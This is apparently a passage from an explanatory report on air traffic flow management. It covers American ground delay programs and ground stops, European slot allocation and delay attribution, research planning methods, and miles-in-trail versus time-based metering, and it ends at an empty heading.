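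If Airline A reports this and the FAA simply closes the gap, the five flights behind the slot each move up by two minutes. Of the 10 minutes saved, Airline A gets 2 and its competitors get 8. If Airline A doesn't report it, it keeps the slot and may find another flight to put there.

Reporting that a flight would be late could even lengthen its delay. Suppose the fifth flight, due at 12:04 with a slot at 12:08, has a fault that will make it four minutes late. It can still use its slot. But if the airline reports a new arrival time of 12:08, and the FAA orders the queue by the latest estimates, the flight drops behind the three due at 12:05, 12:06 and 12:07. Its new slot is 12:14, so it arrives ten minutes late instead of four.

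As a result, the FAA could reserve landing slots for flights that no longer existed while other aircraft waited on the ground.

### Ration-by-schedule, substitution and compression

In the 1990s, the FAA and the airlines developed collaborative decision making, in which airlines send their schedule changes to Flight Schedule Monitor and everyone works from the same updated list. The FAA also changed the rules for allocating slots to make honest reporting worthwhile for airlines.

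**Ration-by-schedule** allocates slots by the original scheduled arrival times, even if flights have since been delayed or cancelled. In the example, the fifth flight is late but keeps its slot at 12:08, and Airline A keeps the slot at 12:04 even after cancelling the flight that was going to use it.

**Substitution** lets an airline exchange slots among its own flights. Suppose it has a small regional aircraft due at 12:00 with a slot at 12:30, and a full long-haul aircraft due at 12:20 with a slot at 13:10. Swapping the slots cuts the larger aircraft's delay from 50 minutes to 10 and raises the smaller one's from 30 to 70. The total delay stays at 80 minutes, and the FAA requires that a trade leave it unchanged. The command center may refuse substitutions when arrival rates are changing quickly or its staff are too busy.

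**Compression** fills slots that an airline cannot use itself, and compensates the airline with a later slot that it can use. In the example, it works like this:

1. The slot at 12:04 is open. Airline A's other flight is not due until 12:06, so it cannot use it.
2. The fourth flight, which belongs to another airline and is due at 12:03, moves up from 12:06 to 12:04.
3. Airline A receives the slot at 12:06 in return and moves its seventh flight there from 12:12.
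4. Airline A has no more flights for the slot at 12:12, so the eighth flight moves there from 12:14.

| Flight | Due | Original slot | Original delay (minutes) | Slot after compression | New delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 0 | 12:00 | 0 |
| 2 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 1 | 12:02 | 1 |
| 3 (Airline A) | 12:02 | 12:04 | 2 | Cancelled | – |
| 4 | 12:03 | 12:06 | 3 | 12:04 | 1 |
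| 5 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 4 | 12:08 | 4 |
| 6 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 5 | 12:10 | 5 |
| 7 (Airline A) | 12:06 | 12:12 | 6 | 12:06 | 0 |
| 8 | 12:07 | 12:14 | 7 | 12:12 | 5 |
| Total | | | 28 | | 16 |

Cancelling the third flight removes its two minutes of delay, leaving 26, and compression reduces this to 16. Simply closing the gap would also have left 16, but Airline A would have received only 2 of the 10 minutes saved, instead of the 6 it gets with compression. No other flight lands later than it would have if Airline A had not reported the cancellation. The fifth and sixth flights do worse than if the gap had been closed, which would have saved them two minutes each.

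The 10 minutes saved are assigned delay, which may differ from the delay flights experience. If the cloud lifts early and the FAA cancels the program, some of the assigned delay would not have happened even without compression. A fair measure of compression's benefits would compare actual landings and waiting times in similar weather with and without it.

Software now looks for such improvements during a program, a process called adaptive compression, so a flight's take-off time can move earlier at short notice. The flight can benefit only if its crew, passengers and aircraft are ready.

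Hoang and Delahaye (2025), in *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic*, explain why simple queues are still used after decades of research on methods that could reduce total delay further. They discuss Europe, where flights get slots in the order they planned to reach the restricted area. Flight plans change constantly, so recalculating the best solution every 15 minutes would keep changing take-off times and force airlines to rearrange aircraft and crews repeatedly. A stable plan may therefore be worth more than a slightly shorter total delay. The same reasoning would apply equally to American airlines.

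### Acting early or waiting for a better forecast

Managers must commit to a delay earlier for longer flights. If a five-hour flight is due at noon, the command center must assign its delay by 7 a.m., based on a forecast for five hours ahead. For a one-hour flight due at the same time, it can wait until 11 a.m., when it may already be clear whether the cloud is lifting.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to hold a flight. Let g be the cost of a minute's wait on the ground, a the cost of a minute's wait in the air, and p the probability that the arrival rate will still be low when the flight gets there. Holding the flight costs g for each minute whether or not the weather improves. Letting it go costs a for each minute if the rate is still low, and nothing if it has recovered. If the wait would be equally long in both places, letting the flight go is cheaper on average when:

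p × a < g, or p < g ÷ a

If waiting in the air costs twice as much as on the ground, the flight should leave on time unless the chance of a low rate is above 50%. At three times the cost, the threshold falls to 33%.

The calculation treats each flight separately, but the same bad weather affects all of them. If the command center releases 40 flights and the cloud stays, all 40 may need to circle at once. Fuel and the controllers' workload limit how many can do so, whatever the average cost. Managers therefore have reason to be more cautious than the formula implies, especially when many aircraft are due.

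Caution can also cause delay, because an unused landing slot cannot be recovered. In a continuous queue at 30 landings an hour, one empty slot makes every flight behind it two minutes later than necessary. With 100 flights in the queue, that adds up to 200 minutes of delay. If the weather improves earlier than expected, dozens of slots can go unused.

A small queue in the air reduces this waste, because a waiting aircraft can land when another misses its slot. The FAA's *FSM 9.0 Training Guide* describes the aim of these programs as full use of arrival capacity with "minimal airborne delays", which allows some waiting in the air. Setting the arrival rate slightly above what managers expect the airport to handle would keep a few aircraft waiting nearby, but it would also give approach controllers more work when the airport is already short of capacity.

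Researchers have studied the choice mathematically for decades. Hoang and colleagues trace the work to a model by Richetta and Odoni, which calculated ground delays to minimise total delay at a single airport. Later models added networks of airports, routes and sectors, and some allow for uncertain capacity. In practice, managers still choose the rate and scope, and the software only assigns the slots.

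### Which flights bear the delay

Limiting a program to nearby airports lets managers wait longer before deciding, but shifts more of the delay onto short flights. In the eight-flight queue before the cancellation, suppose the second, fourth, sixth and eighth flights come from distant airports and are exempt. They take the first slots they can use, at 12:02, 12:04, 12:06 and 12:08. The first flight still lands at 12:00, but the third, fifth and seventh must wait until 12:10, 12:12 and 12:14.

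| | Delay if all flights are included (minutes) | Delay if distant flights are exempt (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Four distant flights | 16 | 4 |
| Four nearby flights | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The exemption doubles the delay of nearby flights without changing the total delay. It can still be the better choice if the weather is likely to improve, because the command center can release nearby flights quickly. But passengers on short routes then wait longer for a flexibility that benefits everyone, and airlines with many regional flights may bear more than their share of the delay.

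Ration-by-schedule treats small and large airlines alike when it first assigns slots, but large airlines have more options afterwards. An airline with 30 flights in a program can swap slots among them to move its most important ones forward, which an airline with one flight can't do. An airline that cancels a flight also benefits from compression only if it has a later flight that can move up. If the third flight in the example had belonged to an airline with no other flights, competitors would have received all 10 minutes. Hoang and colleagues describe proposals for slot markets, in which airlines could earn credits or receive compensation for slots they give up.

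Private and charter flights have a different problem, since many of them file their flight plans only a few hours before departure. If a flight plan arrives after the program has started, the software has not yet reserved a slot for that flight. The FAA has handled such flights in three ways, which NBAA describes:

- The original method gave slots only to flights that the FAA already knew about. Late filers received a delay from a table.
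- A later method left extra slots empty in each hour and gave a late filer the next open one.
- Since 2011, the Unified Delay Program has first added the average delay of other flights due in the same 15 minutes, and only then looked for an open slot. It also reserves fewer slots, based on how many late filers the airport has had in the past.

Suppose a business jet files late and wants to land at 12:20, when other flights are waiting an average of 40 minutes. The software first moves its landing time to 13:00. If the next open slot is at 13:12, the jet's delay is 52 minutes.

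NBAA warns its members that such delays can become excessive and advises them to file before a program begins. Before the 2011 rule, however, a late filer might have gotten an open slot almost immediately, ahead of flights already in the queue. The rule removed that advantage. The FAA's *JO 7210.3CC CHG 3* (2022) amended the agency's order to stress that the Unified Delay Program is the preferred method.

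### Ground stops

To run a ground delay program, managers need an arrival rate and enough notice to assign take-off times. When they have neither, they can order a ground stop, which keeps all flights that meet certain criteria on the ground until further notice. The criteria may be a destination, a sector on the route or a type of aircraft. A ground stop overrides every other flow measure, so a flight must wait even if its controlled take-off time has arrived.

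The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)* describes the ground stop as one of the most restrictive measures and requires managers to consider alternatives first. They may use one when, for example, a runway is closed, an airport is close to gridlock, a sector is near saturation, or a control facility cannot provide its normal service. A local facility can order a stop within its own area if it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes, but it must notify the command center beforehand. For wider or longer stops, the command center issues an advisory with the reason, the time of the next update and the probability of an extension.

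Ground stops mostly affect short flights because longer ones bound for the same airport are already in the air (NBAA, *Ground Stop*). If the problem continues, the command center usually replaces the stop with a ground delay program, which lets flights depart at a controlled rate. On 22 November 2026, after a Delta Air Lines system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, the FAA stopped Delta's flights to Atlanta at the airline's request, then moved to a ground delay program (Silverman, 2026, *Busiest US airports hit by ground stops two days in a row*).

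#### O'Hare, 23 November 2026

The next day, the FAA stopped flights bound for O'Hare because the Chicago area's approach control facility was short of staff. This facility guides aircraft between the airport and the high-altitude sectors, so a shortage there can reduce landings even when the runways and weather are fine. An earlier advisory had warned that arriving flights might have to circle and could be delayed by up to 30 minutes.

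The stop began at 10:40 a.m., according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Temporarily Grounded Departures at O'Hare Citing Staffing Shortfall* (2026), and was to last until at least 12:15 p.m., according to Xinhua's *U.S. FAA briefly grounds O'Hare-bound flights due to staffing constraints* (2026). Aero Crew News described it as a halt to flights leaving O'Hare, but the FAA's statement referred to flights bound for O'Hare, which were waiting at other airports around the country.

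The FAA's advisory listed 2,211 minutes of assigned delay, with an average of 48 minutes per flight and a maximum of 82, which implies about 46 delayed flights. O'Hare had about 860,000 take-offs and landings in 2025, or nearly 1,200 landings a day, so the stop directly delayed about 4% of an average day's arrivals. This figure excludes later flights that had to wait for the same aircraft or crew.

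#### The nationwide stop of 13 November 2026

Ten days earlier, the FAA had halted departures across the whole country because of a technical failure. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), which relays the agency's account, reports that excess data flooded the FAA's telecommunications network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 high-altitude control centers and spread to several approach control facilities. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack. The network stabilised after the contractor that runs it blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas, that were sending the excess traffic.

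The stop lasted from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots failed, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

Managers could not have set a sensible arrival rate because they could not know from one minute to the next which centers would have working radar and radios. Holding departures kept more aircraft from entering the system but did not help the roughly 3,500 already in the air. Controllers had to guide them down using the frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, and all landed safely. Military, law enforcement and life-saving flights continued. The FAA also began letting some other flights depart before it lifted the stop, as ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) reported that evening.

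Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines, though the FAA does not attribute all of these to the stop. Xinhua reported about 20,000 disrupted flights.

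## Allocating take-off times and attributing delay in Europe

A European regulation queues flights in the order they planned to enter the regulated airspace, whereas an American ground delay program orders them by scheduled arrival time at the airport. The Network Manager calculates the take-off times with software called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA). European staff call the controlled take-off time a "slot", although it is unrelated to an airport slot.

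### From an expected overload to a regulation

Suppose staff at a local flow position expect 38 flights to enter a sector between 10:00 and 11:00, but the sector's monitoring value is 30. Pierre expects them to look for extra capacity first, for instance by opening another sector. They can also ask the Network Manager for a prepared "scenario" that reroutes flights or keeps them at lower altitudes. If a regulation is still necessary, they specify its period, rate and reason.

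For overloads expected the next day, local staff should enter their configurations and monitoring values by 12:30 UTC in winter or 11:30 UTC in summer. If they don't respond within another hour, the Network Manager assumes that they agree with its draft plan. The Network Manager can simulate a regulation before applying it to live traffic.

If the Network Manager thinks a requested regulation would harm the wider network or conflict with airlines' plans, it discusses the request with the local position. If they can't agree, it must still implement the regulation and may log the disagreement for later review. This protects controllers from being overruled on safety, but also lets a centre impose delay on the rest of the network.

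Local staff may request precautionary regulations the day before, without a definite overload to resolve, but only for the hours between midnight and 09:00 UTC. On the day, staff check whether each one is still necessary.

Plans often change late. According to Hoang and Delahaye, EUROCONTROL found that local positions made rapid updates to regulations twice as often in 2023 as in 2022.

### Thirty entries an hour

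The software divides the hour by the permitted rate to get the spacing between flights:

Spacing = 60 ÷ 30 = 2 minutes

It then goes through the flights in order of planned entry. Each one gets the first free place that is no earlier than its planned entry time. The delay at the sector boundary also applies to take-off:

Controlled take-off time = planned take-off time + (allocated entry time − planned entry time)

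Here are the first eight flights in an invented example:

| Flight | Planned take-off | Planned entry | Allocated entry | Delay (minutes) | Controlled take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:35 | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 | 09:35 |
| 2 | 08:51 | 10:01 | 10:02 | 1 | 08:52 |
| 3 | 09:21 | 10:01 | 10:04 | 3 | 09:24 |
| 4 | 09:47 | 10:02 | 10:06 | 4 | 09:51 |
| 5 | 08:29 | 10:04 | 10:08 | 4 | 08:33 |
| 6 | 09:35 | 10:05 | 10:10 | 5 | 09:40 |
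| 7 | 09:10 | 10:05 | 10:12 | 7 | 09:17 |
| 8 | 09:54 | 10:14 | 10:14 | 0 | 09:54 |

Flight 8 has no delay because a gap in the traffic let the queue clear. If demand stays above the rate, the delay keeps growing. With 38 evenly spaced flights in the hour, the last one would wait almost 16 minutes and the total delay would be about 296 minutes. Eight flights would still be waiting for a place at 11:00. If demand then fell to 20 an hour, the regulation would have to continue for another 48 minutes to clear them.

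According to the online guide *ATFM Regulations*, the queue excludes flights already airborne, flights from outside the area covered by European flow management, and exempt flights such as those carrying heads of state or on search and rescue. Local staff can also exclude particular flows, such as domestic flights. The remaining flights absorb all the delay. Hungary's provider, HungaroControl (2015), warns airlines that it treats wrongly claiming special handling in a flight plan as a serious breach, because most such claims exempt the flight from restrictions.

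### Departure windows, improvements and swaps

A flight may take off from five minutes before its controlled time to ten minutes after it, so Flight 7 could leave any time from 09:12 to 09:27. This 15-minute window is more than seven times the two-minute spacing, so flights can comply with their take-off times and still enter the sector bunched together or out of order. Take-off windows could produce some of the random variation that Wangnick found in Maastricht's sectors.

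Most crews comply with their take-off windows, but compliance varies widely between airports. ATC Network reports that, among the 30 busiest European airports in summer 2024, the share of regulated flights that left outside their window ranged from 0.3% at Oslo to 21% at Istanbul Sabiha Gökçen.

The Network Manager normally sends the take-off time two hours before the flight is due to leave its parking stand. HungaroControl asks airlines to file their flight plans at least three hours ahead if they expect restrictions. After the take-off time is sent, places open up as other flights are cancelled, change route or run late, and the software offers them to flights further back. An airline can report that a flight is ready to leave early, which makes the flight a candidate for an earlier place.

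Airlines can also ask to swap the times of two flights. EUROCONTROL (2022) allows up to three swaps per flight, provided that the same measure affects both flights. The request must arrive before the departure airport has committed the flight to its take-off sequence:

Deadline = controlled take-off time − taxi time − time needed to remove the flight from the sequence − 3 minutes

With a take-off time of 10:40, a 12-minute taxi and 10 minutes to change the sequence, the deadline would be 10:18. Network Manager staff can still refuse a swap because of conditions elsewhere in the network.

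A flight that can't take off within its window needs a new take-off time, as does one that the software has suspended because it didn't appear on radar. The old slot may go unused, because only a flight ready to leave at short notice could fill it.

### Flights that cross several regulations

A long flight may pass through several restricted sectors, each with its own queue, but it can have only one take-off time. CASA therefore gives it the longest of the delays. The Network Manager calls the regulation that causes this delay the most penalising regulation. In the statistics, the whole delay is recorded under that regulation's location and reason.

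Suppose a flight crosses regulations A, B and C, which on their own would delay it by 12, 20 and 18 minutes. It waits 20 minutes, all charged to B:

| Regulation | Delay required (minutes) | Delay charged (minutes) | Delay if shared minute by minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Assigning each regulation the delay it required would record 50 minutes of delay for a 20-minute wait. The European rule avoids this by assigning every minute to one location and one cause. But it greatly overstates B's effect on this flight. Without B, the flight would still have waited 18 minutes for C, only two minutes less.

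The last column shows a possible alternative that splits the first 12 minutes equally among all three regulations, splits the next six between B and C, and assigns the last two to B. This would be fairer to B's provider, but every flight would need a more complicated calculation, and a change to one regulation could alter the delay attributed to the others. Under either method, a provider's total does not show how much delay would disappear if that provider had unlimited capacity.

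### Reason codes and who chooses them

The local flow position supplies the reason when it requests a regulation. EUROCONTROL's main codes are these:

| Reason | Code | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control capacity | C | Demand exceeds the declared or expected capacity, or complex traffic reduces that capacity |
| Staffing | S | An unplanned shortage of staff reduces the expected capacity |
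| Industrial action | I | A strike or other action by air traffic control staff reduces capacity |
| Weather | W | Storms, wind, low visibility or other weather reduces capacity |
| Equipment | T | Air traffic control equipment fails or works poorly |

Other codes cover airport capacity, military use of airspace, accidents and special events. The airline receives the code in the same message as its take-off time. "CE 81", for example, combines C for capacity, E for en route and 81, the matching number in the airlines' international list of delay causes.

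ICAO's *Amendments to Asia Pacific Region AFTN AMHS based Interface Control Document* (2025) proposes that the Asia-Pacific region adopt the full European set of codes to help with analysis after operations. In Europe, the codes also have financial consequences, because incentive schemes can exclude delay from causes considered outside a provider's control.

#### Capacity or staffing?

By definition, the staffing code covers only unplanned shortages. Suppose a centre needs six sectors for its summer traffic but has enough controllers for only four. It plans for four, and when demand exceeds what they can handle, it records the delay under the capacity code. If a controller then falls ill and the centre can open only three, it uses the staffing code. The long-term shortage may cause far more delay than the illness, but none of that delay is recorded under staffing.

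An airline can reasonably object that this hides the real cause, since the airspace could take more flights if the provider had hired and trained enough people. Providers can reply that the codes record what went wrong compared with the day's plan, and that busy flow staff can't be expected to decide whether the centre should have recruited more people years earlier. Both points are sound, but the airlines' matters more to anyone using the codes to decide what to fix. Comparing the number of sectors open during a regulation with the maximum the centre could have opened would show more than the code does.

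Weather raises a similar problem. When a storm crosses a sector that was already close to its limit, the provider can argue that the regulation would have been unnecessary in clear skies, while an airline can argue that a well-staffed centre would have opened another sector and handled the same storm with less delay. The Network Manager has a threshold for identifying weather that affects en-route capacity. According to Pierre, the weather must reduce capacity by at least 15% or make the traffic more complex, and hourly demand must be at least 70% of capacity. This threshold doesn't determine how much of the delay was caused by the storm and how much by the shortage of sectors.

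#### Whose delay?

Providers also have reason to dispute delay caused by problems in another country's airspace. If controllers in one country strike, airlines may route flights through a neighbouring country, whose centre then needs its own regulations. The resulting delay is recorded as the neighbour's capacity delay. The neighbour can argue that its sectors would have coped with their normal traffic, while the other provider can reply that it does not choose the airlines' routes or set its neighbour's capacity. EUROCONTROL has a procedure for correcting the measurement, classification or assignment of delay after the day of operations, but someone still has to judge what the traffic would have been without the strike.

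Airlines and providers can also disagree about individual flights. Flow management delay is measured from the take-off time the airline requested, even if the aircraft could not have left then. If a flight has 20 minutes of flow delay but its aircraft arrives 25 minutes late from the previous trip, the statistics still record 20 minutes against the provider unless the airline has updated its plan, even though the flight would have been late anyway. Conversely, a flow delay in the morning may make the same aircraft late for three more flights that day, but the flow management statistics count only the morning delay.

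### How one regulation overloads another sector

A ground delay moves a flight to a later time in every sector on its route. Suppose a second sector can take 40 entries an hour and expects 38 between 11:00 and 12:00. If a regulation elsewhere pushes four flights from just before 11:00 to just after, that sector will have 42. Its flow position may then request another regulation, which moves those flights again, along with others.

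Hoang and colleagues call this "regulation cascading". They also attribute it to the rule for flights that cross several regulations. CASA first calculates all the queues, then gives each such flight the longest of its delays, so the flight reaches the other restricted sectors later than the times calculated for it there.

The planner Regulation Zero 2 was tested on seven days of European traffic from July and August 2023, with between 22,429 and 24,833 flights a day. It builds an ordered list of regulations. After trying each one, it recalculates traffic across the network before choosing the next, and it looks several steps ahead. It groups flights with similar routes and can restrict one group instead of every flight entering a sector. Within each regulation, flights still queue in order of planned entry.

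The table gives totals for the seven days. An excess entry is one above a sector's hourly capacity. The study checks a rolling hour every 15 minutes, so one flight can be counted up to four times.

| Method | Change in excess entries | Total delay (minutes) | Flights delayed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap each overloaded sector at its capacity, worst first | +112,700 | 2,530,905 | 1,870 |
| Adjust individual flights | −3,547 | 11,220 | 396 |
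| Regulation Zero 2 | −10,160 | 63,389 | 260 |

Capping every overloaded sector made the overload worse on all seven days. Caps in French and Spanish airspace, for instance, created new overloads mainly in British airspace. This result shows the risk of uncoordinated regulations, but it doesn't measure how well European flow managers do now, since they can coordinate and withdraw a regulation that causes trouble. The team had too little data on past regulations to compare its plans with real ones.

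Regulation Zero 2 removed almost three times as many excess entries as adjusting individual flights, but imposed about twice as much delay per entry removed. It also concentrated the delay, which averaged 35 minutes per delayed flight, compared with 4 minutes when flights were adjusted individually. Its overall score was higher partly because the study treated each excess entry as equivalent to 10 minutes of delay. With a value below about 8 minutes, adjusting individual flights would have scored higher.

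The estimate that cascading can halve the effect of a set of regulations comes from a further test, in which the team switched off the planner's ability to look ahead. On four of the days, the same number of regulations then removed 37% to 54% fewer excess entries. This is good evidence for planning regulations in sequence, but the test did not measure losses in daily operations.

The planner took two to two and a half hours to plan a full day, which would be fast enough for planning the day before. The Network Manager does not use the planner, and the team still has to test it on R-NEST, EUROCONTROL's network simulator.

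#### Coordination without a central plan

Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, looked at what would happen if each sector adjusted take-off times for its own share of the flights. Each sector tries to minimise a cost:

Cost = own overload + κ × overload in all other sectors

The factor κ ranges from 0, when a sector considers only itself, to 1, when it gives every sector equal weight. Sectors take turns changing their flights' departure times, and a rule forbids changes that would create a new overload elsewhere. Im and colleagues proved that under this rule the process always settles after a finite number of rounds, though some overload may remain.

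In simulations with a month of flights through the Brest region of France, even a very small κ reduced overload substantially. The results were close to those of a central optimiser and better than those of a central first-come, first-served queue. This suggests that local flow positions may not need to prioritise the network's interests over their own, as long as they avoid creating new problems for others. But the model assumes that all sectors share the same up-to-date forecast and have fixed capacities, and it assigns each flight to one sector for scheduling. European flow positions do not work this way, and the method remains theoretical.

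### Planning delays and sector openings together

Local staff choose a sector configuration and then regulate the traffic that exceeds its capacity. But the best configuration depends on which flights they delay, and the delays depend on which sectors are open. In two 2026 studies, a team at TU Wien and the University of Potsdam tried to solve both problems at once.

Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming*, used an exact method, which searches for the best possible solution and can prove it is the best. They tested it on artificial networks with 10 to 100 flights. The best version reduced the average overload from 92 to 23 before reaching the 30-minute time limit. A simplified stand-in for CASA, which could only delay flights, removed all the overload in about seven seconds, but with 11 times as much delay.

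Beiser and colleagues consider the exact method's result the better trade-off, although their definition of a valid solution requires zero overload. The test was also far from real traffic, since each sector had a capacity of only one aircraft an hour and the stand-in for CASA delayed flights by an average of about 43 hours.

For larger problems, *ASPaeroFlow* (Beiser, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that gives up the guarantee of finding the best solution. The method works through the overloads one at a time. For each, it considers two of the flights involved, a few delays and alternative routes for them, and whether to split the sector, then picks the best combination.

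They ran it on 1,889 test cases with up to 31,622 flights, most of them generated by software. Within 30 minutes, it removed all overload in 1,717 cases, compared with 1,481 for the stand-in for CASA. A version that changed the sectors before delaying or rerouting flights removed all overload in 1,734 cases.

In 571 cases, this two-step version needed only sector changes. In the other 1,318, planning everything together gave the better result 864 times, the two-step version did so 441 times, and they tied 13 times. Planning everything together therefore seems most useful when opening more sectors isn't enough.

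Changing sectors helped much more than rerouting or longer delays. On average across the large test cases, versions that could change sectors had 65% less overload and 85% less arrival delay than versions that could not. Beiser and colleagues suggest that a split sector can keep preventing overloads later in the day, while a delayed flight may cause a new overload.

The size of this benefit depends on the model's generous assumption that a team of controllers is available for every new sector. In the model, splitting a sector in two can also double its capacity, whereas Maastricht gained less from each further split. ASPaeroFlow is a research prototype, and it would need data on how many qualified controllers were on shift before a control centre could use its plans.

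## Spacing aircraft in the air by distance or by time

After take-off, controllers can still thin out a stream of traffic by widening the gaps between aircraft. They can set the gap as a distance, which is called a miles-in-trail restriction, or give each aircraft a time to cross a particular point, which is called time-based metering. The FAA began moving from distance to time in 1996, but it still uses both.

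### From miles to aircraft per hour

A miles-in-trail restriction sets the minimum distance between successive aircraft on the same path. As on a runway, dividing ground speed by that distance gives the hourly flow:

Flow = 480 knots ÷ 20 nautical miles = 24 aircraft an hour, or one every 2.5 minutes

| Spacing (nautical miles) | Gap at 480 knots (minutes) | Flow at 480 knots | Flow at 420 knots |
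|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 48 an hour | 42 an hour |
| 20 | 2.5 | 24 | 21 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 16 | 14 |
| 40 | 5 | 12 | 10.5 |

The last column shows the same stream slowed by a 60-knot headwind. The distance between aircraft also shrinks as they slow to land. Two aircraft 5 miles apart at 480 knots would be only 2.5 miles apart after slowing to 240 knots. Controllers therefore need wider gaps at high altitude than the separation rules alone require.

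Managers mostly use these restrictions to protect a busy airport or to help streams merge. In the MITRE paper *The Miles-in-Trail Impact Assessment Capability*, Ostwald, Topiwala and DeArmon wrote that managers had to choose a value largely from experience, because they had no tool for checking how it would affect traffic.

### Passing a restriction upstream

A center often cannot create the gaps by itself. If ten aircraft enter its airspace one minute apart and must leave 2.5 minutes apart, the tenth has to lose 13.5 minutes, which may take more room than the center has. Its managers can then ask the previous center to deliver the aircraft already spaced out, and that center may pass part of the request further back. Managers call this a passback.

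*Development of Miles-in-Trail Passback Restrictions for Air Traffic Management*, a 2014 NASA conference paper by Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco, describes a restriction from 3 July 2012. A sector in the Minneapolis center had too much traffic, so Minneapolis asked the Denver center for 40 miles between eastbound jets over Aberdeen, South Dakota. The restriction lasted more than 11 hours. Managers typically based such requests on values they had used before, even though the traffic might have changed.

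Streams need wider spacing before they merge. If two equal streams join and the combined stream needs gaps of 20 miles, each needs gaps of 40 miles beforehand so that aircraft from the other can fit in between.

A single spacing for each stream works less well when the streams are unequal. Sheth and Gutierrez-Nolasco simulated ten flights from Los Angeles, one a minute, and ten from San Francisco, one every two minutes. The best order over Aberdeen was one San Francisco flight, then two from Los Angeles, and so on. San Francisco flights therefore needed gaps of 60 miles at first, but only 20 once the last Los Angeles flight had passed. The model averaged the gaps over the whole period and rounded down, giving recommended spacings of 35 miles for San Francisco and 25 for Los Angeles. At 480 knots, those spacings would let through about 33 aircraft an hour while both streams lasted, but only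 24 an hour could pass Aberdeen. Controllers between those boundaries and Aberdeen would have had to delay the excess aircraft.

The paper also simulated four hours of real traffic from August 2012, with a 30-mile restriction at Aberdeen. Without passbacks, the restriction added 821 minutes of delay. Strict passbacks, with gaps of 50 and 55 miles at the two furthest boundaries, raised this by 49% to 1,225 minutes. When flights could wait up to 15 minutes on the ground and lose two minutes in the air before each boundary, those gaps fell to 20 and 10 miles and the delay fell to 769 minutes, 6% less than without passbacks.

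### Why fixed gaps leave places empty

Fixed spacing reserves a share of the merged stream for each incoming stream, whether or not it has aircraft to fill it. Suppose a point can take one aircraft every two minutes, and managers require four minutes between aircraft in each of two streams. Six flights arrive from the west and two from the south:

| Flight | Predicted crossing | Crossing with fixed gaps | Delay (minutes) | Crossing with a shared schedule | Delay (minutes) |
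|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West 1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 0 | 12:00 | 0 |
| West 2 | 12:01 | 12:04 | 3 | 12:02 | 1 |
| West 3 | 12:03 | 12:08 | 5 | 12:04 | 1 |
| West 4 | 12:04 | 12:12 | 8 | 12:06 | 2 |
| South 1 | 12:05 | 12:06 | 1 | 12:08 | 3 |
| West 5 | 12:06 | 12:16 | 10 | 12:10 | 4 |
| West 6 | 12:08 | 12:20 | 12 | 12:12 | 4 |
| South 2 | 12:12 | 12:14 | 2 | 12:14 | 2 |
| Total | | | 41 | | 17 |

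With fixed gaps, the places at 12:02, 12:10 and 12:18 go unused, and the last flight crosses six minutes later than it would with a shared schedule. A manager could reduce the waste by giving the western stream a shorter gap, but would have to change it again whenever the traffic mix changed. The shared schedule adjusts automatically, though it makes the first southern flight wait two minutes longer.

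### How time-based metering works

The FAA's system for building such schedules is called Time Based Flow Management (TBFM). It works in this order:

1. Software predicts when each aircraft will reach a meter fix, a point on the way into the airspace around the airport.
2. It gives each aircraft a scheduled crossing time, with gaps that depend on factors such as aircraft size and how many aircraft the airport can accept.
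3. It subtracts the predicted time from the scheduled one and shows the controller how much delay the aircraft still has to absorb.
4. The controller slows the aircraft, turns it onto a longer path or, if the delay is too long for either, puts it in a holding pattern.

Slowing down works best with plenty of distance. An aircraft that slows from 480 to 450 knots loses 1 minute 40 seconds over 200 miles and 3 minutes 20 seconds over 400 miles. If West 6 in the example slowed down 400 miles out, it would need only about five extra miles of flying to complete its four-minute delay.

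At that distance, the flight may still be in another center's airspace. The FAA therefore added extended metering, which sets another scheduled time at an arc well before the meter fix. Controllers upstream absorb part of the delay before the arc, and those closer to the airport absorb the rest. A related function calculates the speed an aircraft needs to arrive on time.

The schedule spaces aircraft only approximately. The FAA's *4th TBO Industry Day* (2022), a presentation on managing flights by time, counts an aircraft as compliant if it crosses the fix within 1.5 minutes of its scheduled time, early or late. If two aircraft are scheduled two minutes apart, both could comply and still cross in the wrong order, so controllers near the airport have to finish the spacing.

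### Fitting in flights from nearby airports

A flight from a nearby airport may still be at the gate when the software schedules the stream of aircraft it will join. If that stream is already full, controllers have little time to make room for the flight after take-off.

TBFM can instead reserve a place before the flight leaves. In the example, the next free place is at 12:16, so a flight that needs 35 minutes to reach the fix should take off at 11:41. The FAA counts the flight as compliant if it takes off between 2.5 minutes before that time and 1.5 minutes after. This four-minute window is narrower than the ten minutes allowed in a ground delay program, because a short flight leaves little room to correct an error.

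Some flights receive one take-off time from a ground delay program and another from metering. If the program assigns 11:35 and metering then assigns 11:41, the flight waits six more minutes. The FAA tracks this extra delay separately, and it is negative when metering assigns an earlier time.

By August 2022, the FAA had introduced a tool for coordinating these departures at Denver and three other Colorado airports, six airports in Florida and several in the Northeast. The agency planned to extend the tool to all its high-altitude control centers in 2023.

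### What evaluations found

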